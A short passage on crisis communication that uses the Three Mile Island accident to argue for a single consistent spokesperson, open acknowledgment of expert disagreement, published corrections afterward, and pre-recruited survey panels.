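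Naming one spokesperson is not enough if colleagues keep giving their own accounts. On the Friday of the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter sent Harold Denton, a senior official of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to the plant to speak for the agency. Yet the commission's staff near Washington contributed to a scare about the hydrogen bubble the next evening. When experts disagree, the spokesperson should say so and explain what would settle the question.

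After an event, investigators should publish what happened and which early statements were wrong, even if this takes months and few people are still following the story. Researchers should find out what people believed and did, ideally by questioning a panel recruited beforehand. A government or foundation could fund such a panel now, at little cost compared with most other preparations.
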